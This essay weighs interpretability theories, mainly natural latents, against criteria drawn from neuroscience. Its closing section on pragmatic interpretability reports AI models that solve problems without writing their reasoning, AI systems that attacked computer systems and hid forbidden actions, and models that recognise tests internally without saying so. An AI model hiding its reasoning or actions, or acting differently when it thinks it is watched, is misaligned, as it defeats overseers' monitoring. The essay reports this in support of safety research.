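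The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that they have no version for agents who only nearly agree, though they have partial workarounds. Separately trained networks never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that networks with nearly identical outputs can have very different representations.

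### What the 2023 critique got right

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their critique before most of this mathematics existed. They thought abstraction was an important topic but argued that the theory supported much less than its proponents believed.

They objected first that the theorems did not establish the main claims. Wentworth's best-known early result, the Telephone theorem, concerns a chain in which each stage passes information about the starting point to the next. The amount of that information can never rise and can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through "some relatively low-dimensional summary". But the critique's appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, points out that the theorem sets no limit on the size of the summary and holds even for a chain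 that preserves everything. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. The later theorems don't limit the summary's size either, since a natural latent can be as large as the information the parts share.

The critics also objected that the theorems described infinite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy, so most useful summaries would be lost at infinite distance. Wentworth agreed, and later work largely fixed the problem. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes the handling of approximation as a major piece that was missing before, and the error limits above apply to a finite number of coin flips.

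A deeper objection is that the answer depends on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles tend to be on the same side of a room, so that the position of each carries information about the other. We can also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two quantities may be independent. The shared information then disappears, although nothing in the room has changed. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because things mainly affect what is near them, and that no sensible learner would mix variables from five distant places. Jenner doubted that this was enough, because the centre of mass is also a sensible variable.

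Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper does not settle this dispute. It assumes the two agents already agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂. The theory of dopamine has a similar weakness, because it includes no rule for dividing an animal's experience into situations.

The critics' objection about encoding matters most for interpretability. Information-theoretic measures include anything that someone with unlimited computing power could work out. A well-encrypted message keeps all its information, but nobody can read it without the key. Similarly, two networks could contain the same natural latent in forms so different that no practical probe would find it in both. Wentworth fully agreed and said he was working on the problem. The 2025 theorems still guarantee only that a translation exists, not that the latent lies along a direction, so they can't support the linear representation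 hypothesis.

### Do natural latents exist?

The theorems describe what follows if a natural latent exists, but Wentworth and Lorell state that one does not always exist. An exact natural latent requires a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either part, like the colour of the two cards, and the parts must be independent once that quantity is known. They give intuitive examples of approximate natural latents, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be estimated from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, one portion provides almost no further information about another that is far away.

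It is easy to find a latent that meets the conditions badly, as Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, showed in work with Jeremy Gillen. A latent that simply copies X₁ satisfies mediation perfectly. A latent that never varies satisfies redundancy perfectly. By choosing the best of these trivial latents, one can always keep the largest error down to

min[I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂), H(X₂ | X₁)]

For the coin, this limit is 3.9 bits, the value given in the table for "no information at all". A natural latent is interesting only if its errors are well below the limit. The coin's bias, rounded to the nearest tenth, meets this condition.

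Gillen then searched by computer for the best latents in a family of simple distributions, which ranged from perfectly correlated to unrelated variables. The best latent that could be worked out from the data was always close to a trivial one, which copied a variable when the correlation was strong and was constant when it was weak. So some simple distributions have no interesting natural latent, and whether the real world resembles them is an empirical question.

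Another difficulty comes from latents that neither part fully determines. A reader of one of the posts gave the example of temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether your skin gets goose pimples. If both happen at the same temperature, then once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the exact temperature. Researchers call the temperature in this case a stochastic natural latent. The theorem requires a deterministic one, such as whether the temperature is above or below the point where the mirror fogs.

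*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed in August 2025 that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with comparable errors. One step of the proof was invalid. The researchers could not repair it and published a new proof in August 2026. The 2025 theorems do not depend on this result, because they assume a deterministic latent, but the result greatly widens the range of cases they cover.

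Having too many natural latents would be as much of a problem for the theory as having none. "Dog" is a natural latent for a collection of dogs, but Adragna points out that grey three-legged dogs also share information, as does every other subset of the collection. The theory does not yet predict which of these latents a network will learn.

Some human concepts fit the definition poorly. You can't tell that there are three objects on a table by examining one of them, so the number three is not a natural latent for the objects. A defender could treat several groups of three as the parts, since any one group is enough to learn the number. But almost any concept can qualify if the parts are chosen to suit it, which again raises the question of who chooses the variables.

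### Attempts to test the hypothesis

Wentworth described the hypothesis in 2021 as an empirical claim and planned a test for each part. For abstractability, researchers would simulate a physical system in detail and check whether a small amount of information is enough to predict its distant effects. For human-compatibility, they would check whether people recognize the resulting summaries. For convergence, they would train networks in a simulated world whose summaries they already knew, then look for those summaries inside the networks.

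All three plans depend on an algorithm to find the summaries, and Wentworth compared this algorithm to a thermometer. *The Pragmascope Idea* describes a version that would take a trained network and output its summaries, so that researchers could compare different architectures trained on the same data. The obvious way to calculate the summaries takes far too long because it requires averaging over every possible arrangement of the irrelevant details.

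The results so far are informal. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Wentworth said the attempt "basically did not work", though the fault may have been in the algorithm rather than the hypothesis. He also calculated "local" abstractions in a network that generates images, and said this worked quite well. He had published neither experiment when the critique appeared.

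Another informal experiment came closer to testing convergence. The experimenter tried to translate interpretable features between simple image generators trained on the same data, using an approximation based on how small changes affect the images. The translation worked much better than an earlier attempt with an image classifier, but the experimenter concluded that it revealed little about the networks' internal workings.

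Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that almost two years had passed without a major test of the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he ran experiments to learn something himself, not to convince others, and that the details he was still working out made it hard to know what an experiment measured. That is a reasonable way to do early research, but it leaves outsiders with little to evaluate.

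The critics also proposed a test using MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Researchers would train a model of which images are likely, then search for the smallest summary that makes the pixels independent of one another. If the theory is right, the summary should contain the digit, something about the handwriting, and little else. Alternatively, they could repeatedly replace each pixel with a plausible value given the others, and check whether the image still shows the same digit. The critics warned that the search might be intractable, that the trained models might not match the true distribution of images closely enough, and that a summary could contain the right information in an unreadable form.

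*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* mentions a way to search real data with less computation, by looking for three variables where any two are independent given the third. Each is then a stochastic natural latent for the other two. The search would show how common natural latents are, but not whether networks learn them.

A stronger test would use the errors to predict how closely trained networks agree. Researchers could build simulated worlds that differ in the error of their best natural latent, while keeping the total amount of shared information the same. They would calculate the errors first, then train networks of several designs in each world. If natural latents drive convergence, the networks should agree most in the worlds with the smallest errors. If they agreed just as strongly in worlds with only trivial latents, something else would have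 to be the cause, such as the networks' shared training methods.

### Scoring the hypothesis

| Mark | Score |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Partly passed |
| Quantitative predictions | Untested |
| Risky tests passed | Untested |
| Confirmation of the mechanism | Untested |

The mathematics is as compact as anything in Hodgkin and Huxley, with two conditions and a theorem that takes a paragraph to prove. The hypothesis as a whole is less compact, because researchers applying it have to choose the parts of the world, the size of error they will accept and the learners they expect to converge. The definition has also changed. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a stronger redundancy condition than earlier posts did, and the 2025 work replaced that condition with the deterministic version.

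The theory's numbers, such as the limit of 0.12 bits for the coin, follow from the definitions, so no experiment could contradict them. The same is true of the capacity limits of superposition. A testable number would have to be a prediction about a real system, such as how closely two networks will agree.

The natural abstraction hypothesis arguably gets a partial pass on risky tests, since Wentworth predicted in 2021 that different learners would converge, and Jha and colleagues later translated between text-embedding models without paired examples. But nobody derived that result from natural latents or checked whether the shared structure satisfies the two conditions, and the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts it equally well. As for the mechanism, researchers have yet to show that when networks share a representation, they do so because it is a natural latent.

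## Objections to using neuroscience's standard

The four criteria come from neuroscience. If they suit nerve cells but not artificial networks, a low score for superposition or universality may be due more to the criteria than to flaws in those ideas.

### Every weight is already known

Hodgkin and Huxley predicted a small current that nobody could yet measure, and physiologists took twenty-one years to detect it. Once a neural network is trained, researchers can read every weight, calculate every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, without waiting for a better instrument. To earn credit for later confirmation of its mechanism, a theory of neural networks may therefore need a discovery that can't happen.

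Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that researchers know a network completely at the level of its arithmetic. But researchers still cannot explain why it handles new inputs as it does. The variables that would explain this, such as features, are hidden patterns in the network's numbers and generally not single weights or neurons. Researchers have to propose them and then look for evidence, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

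Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) showed that complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding it. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers designed the chip, so its workings are known, but Jonas and Kording analysed it with neuroscientists' standard methods. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and found some that only one of the three games needed. These transistors carry out small logical steps, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for that game, but a neuroscientist might have mistaken one for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of a few other transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in displaying it.

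Jonas and Kording could see and intervene on every part of a microprocessor, but neuroscience's methods still did not lead them to the concepts that make the chip intelligible, such as adders, registers and instructions. Interpretability researchers also disable components and look for the inputs that activate them, so they can fail in the same way.

The fourth mark therefore still makes sense for networks if the word "later" is dropped. The gating current was strong evidence because Armstrong and Bezanilla could detect it without assuming that the 1952 equations were right. The delay mattered only because it guaranteed that Hodgkin and Huxley had not seen the answer first. Researchers who study networks have to ensure for themselves that they predict the answer before seeing it.

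For example, suppose a researcher who has seen only a model's activations finds an induction head in the sixth layer. To continue a repeated phrase, this head needs information about which token came just before each position. A head in an earlier layer must write that information into the residual stream, in a direction that the induction head's weights read from. The researcher publishes a prediction of which head this is. A colleague then calculates from the weights which earlier head connects most strongly to the induction head. With twelve heads in each layer, the five earlier layers contain 60 candidates, so a random guess would be right 1 time in 60.

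Another substitute is compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider promising in *Evaluating Explanations*. Researchers use an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. They could always prove this by checking every input, which for addition modulo 113 means 12,769 pairs. If the explanation matches the real mechanism, a much shorter proof can guarantee nearly the same accuracy. Compact proofs could help settle disputes such as the one over how small networks learn to combine card shuffles, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for large models.

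### Each new model can break the rule

The squid axon worked the same way in 1973 as in 1952. AI developers keep changing their architectures, data and training methods, so a regularity in today's models may come from a design choice that they soon abandon.

This may already have happened. Cammarata now blames an early image classifier's architecture for its unreadable last layer, which many researchers had taken as a sign of how networks in general store information. The blogger testingthewaters says outsiders cannot tell whether the recent findings about neurons hold for the leading labs' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over, perhaps until fully recurrent designs become the norm.

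Living things also vary, and the constants in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations differ between kinds of nerve cell, but the equations keep the same form. A law about networks could likewise keep its form while its constants vary. The relationship between a language model's width and its loss may be an example, since an exponent near 1 fits several families of models, even though they differ in how much loss remains however wide the model is. The number of times a fact must appear in training before a model represents it linearly is less encouraging, because it differs between models and no known rule connects the numbers.

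Old networks also change less than squid do. Anyone can still run GPT-2 with exactly the weights that OpenAI released in 2019. The main risk is that nobody will care about results from GPT-2, even if they are still true.

The turnover of models even makes some tests easier. Outside theorists have never examined a newly released network, so they cannot have fitted a prediction published in November to a model that comes out in January. They do have to state which designs the prediction covers, just as a claim about linear representation has to specify a model and a layer. If they add an exception after every release, the theory is no longer compact.

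### Comparing young ideas only with winners

Hodgkin and Huxley's theory is exceptional even within neuroscience. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, writes in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that computational neuroscience hasn't made much progress despite many years of research. If so, most of its ideas might meet the standard as poorly as the four from interpretability do, and comparing those four with three famous successes is bound to make them look weak.

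A standard that few theories meet can still be the right one for judging whether any of the four ideas organizes its field as the best theories in neuroscience did. The standard also doesn't require a theory to meet every criterion, since neither reward prediction error nor efficient coding did.

But choosing the theories after they succeeded creates a second problem that is harder to dismiss. Many forgotten theories may also have been compact, made numerical predictions and passed an early test. If so, the marks describe successful theories but don't help anyone recognize one in advance.

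Researchers could check this with a less selective sample, such as every general hypothesis in a neuroscience textbook from 1960. Raters from outside the field could score each hypothesis using only evidence available by 1970. If the hypotheses that later failed scored as well as those that survived, the marks would be a poor guide to which young theory deserves support. Nobody seems to have done this, so for now the marks are better for judging whether an idea already organizes its field than for predicting whether it will.

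### Frameworks that guide research

A framework can be valuable because it helps researchers decide what to do next, even if it predicts little. A commenter on Sharkey's essay linked to an earlier post that took this into account. The post rated several ideas out of five on criteria adapted from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who popularized the term "paradigm" for a field's shared concepts, methods and standards. The third idea in the table is Anthropic's 2021 description of how a transformer's parts combine mathematically.

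| Idea | Evidence | Generality | Open-endedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Mathematical framework for transformers | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |

Open-endedness is how easily other researchers can build on an idea. Linear representation scored low because a failed test is hard to learn from. If a probe finds no direction for a feature, the cause could be poor data, an unsuitable model or a feature that isn't linear. Superposition got full marks because it pointed to an obvious next project, finding a way to separate the overlapping features.

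That top score also shows why guidance is not enough, because a framework can guide the work of hundreds of people for years and still be wrong about something central. Much of the research on sparse autoencoders started from the belief that neurons mix unrelated features, but the neuron studies of late 2026 suggest that most neurons in language models don't. The post's author had partly anticipated this, and gave superposition only 3 for evidence because neurons can look polysemantic for other reasons.

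Sharkey thinks the field has had a paradigm from the start. In his view, it inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that explains thought using networks of simple units. Researchers who look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron are doing what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with neurons in cats' brains in 1959. Disabling a component of a network resembles cooling part of a brain, and sparse autoencoders descend from Olshausen and Field's work on the visual cortex.

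Sharkey distinguishes two waves within this paradigm. Until about 2021, researchers showed that trained networks contain recognizable structure, but they did not know how to deal with polysemantic neurons. From 2022 they turned to superposition and autoencoders. By 2025 Sharkey believed this second wave was in crisis. Researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature, larger autoencoders kept splitting features into narrower ones, and the practical results were mixed. He suggested instead decomposing the weights into components that add up to the original network, with as few components as possible needed for any one input.

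Adam Shai agreed that the concepts were inherited from neuroscience but was more pessimistic about their value. Sharkey had blamed neuroscience's slow progress on the difficulty of studying brains. Shai suspected that the concepts themselves were wrong. As weak evidence, he said that researchers had not made much progress with the same concepts on language models, where experiments are easy. He also rewrote part of Sharkey's case for decomposing weights, substituting activations for weights, to show how similar it sounded to what researchers were already doing. Sharkey replied that he had never called his method a new paradigm, and that we can't tell from neuroscience's slow progress how far the right ideas are from current ones.

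If Sharkey is right, the second wave guided much research and still ended in crisis, so guiding research cannot substitute for having the marks. Shai criticizes neuroscience's concepts, such as representation, but the marks don't depend on those concepts, as Mendel's theory shows.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a stricter way to give frameworks credit. They measure an explanation's "fruitfulness" by the probability it gives to observations that were not available when someone proposed it, so the number of papers it inspires doesn't matter. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change to the explanation E would increase

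log P(data | E) − complexity of E

Suppose both terms are measured in bits. If an exception takes 30 bits to state and improves the fit by only 10, it makes the theory 20 bits worse, and researchers should reject the exception. If it improves the fit by 40 bits, they should accept it, but the original theory was not hard to vary.

This tests compactness better than counting claims does. For example, the proposal that a feature can occupy any number of dimensions takes only a few words to state, but it allows so many new arrangements that each one becomes less probable. That includes the single directions the original hypothesis predicted, so the amended hypothesis fits those cases worse. Nobody has calculated these quantities for any of the four ideas, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on how to measure simplicity. They also find that circuit research has few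 general principles about which circuits a network is likely to contain, the same gap that limits the weak form of universality.

### Useful tools without a theory

People who build or regulate AI systems may care less about theory than about whether a tool catches a dangerous model. Anthropic's interpretability team announced a move in this direction on 3 December 2026. For years, it had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team says it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

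Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions their developers had forbidden, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

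Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with noticing a test, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%.

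*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues the opposite, that full understanding is still a realistic goal. It describes circuits that are often simple enough to understand completely in a day. To test a circuit, the experimenters replace everything outside it with average activations from the whole training distribution, not just from the task in question. The essay suggests that better measures of interpretability could eventually lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. It concedes that its circuit test is not the strictest available, and that randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

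Engineering methods are often useful before anyone has a theory of them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits their efficiency. The same can be true in interpretability. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words, and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped auditors find, without first identifying a circuit, cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

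But training rewards this pair of models for rebuilding the vector accurately, not for describing it truthfully, so they could in principle develop a private code in which a false sentence stands for a particular vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods, applying the fourth mark to a practical tool. The steering result needs a similar check. It may show how Claude behaves when it doesn't notice a test, but changing the activations may itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. A good theory would also predict when such tools fail, including on models not yet built.

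The changes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are only mild evidence against the four ideas. A team can stop pursuing a complete explanation because it has more urgent work, even if such an explanation is possible. The changes may slow the search for a theory, though, because fewer people will run the tests that the four ideas need.

### The marks in revised form

| Mark | Form that survives the objections |
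|---|---|
| Compactness | The claims are few, and each exception improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity |
| Quantitative predictions | The form of the law holds across the designs it covers, and a stated rule gives any constants that change |
| Risky tests passed | Researchers publish the prediction and the designs it covers before they examine the test model |
| Confirmation of the mechanism | A method with different assumptions finds the predicted parts, with or without a delay |

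Usefulness remains a separate question, because a tool can work for reasons that its inventors have misunderstood.

The revised marks most affect the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The narrower version, limited to transformers and to a stated number of dimensions per feature, would count as a new claim, so its mark on risky tests would be "untested" instead of "failed".
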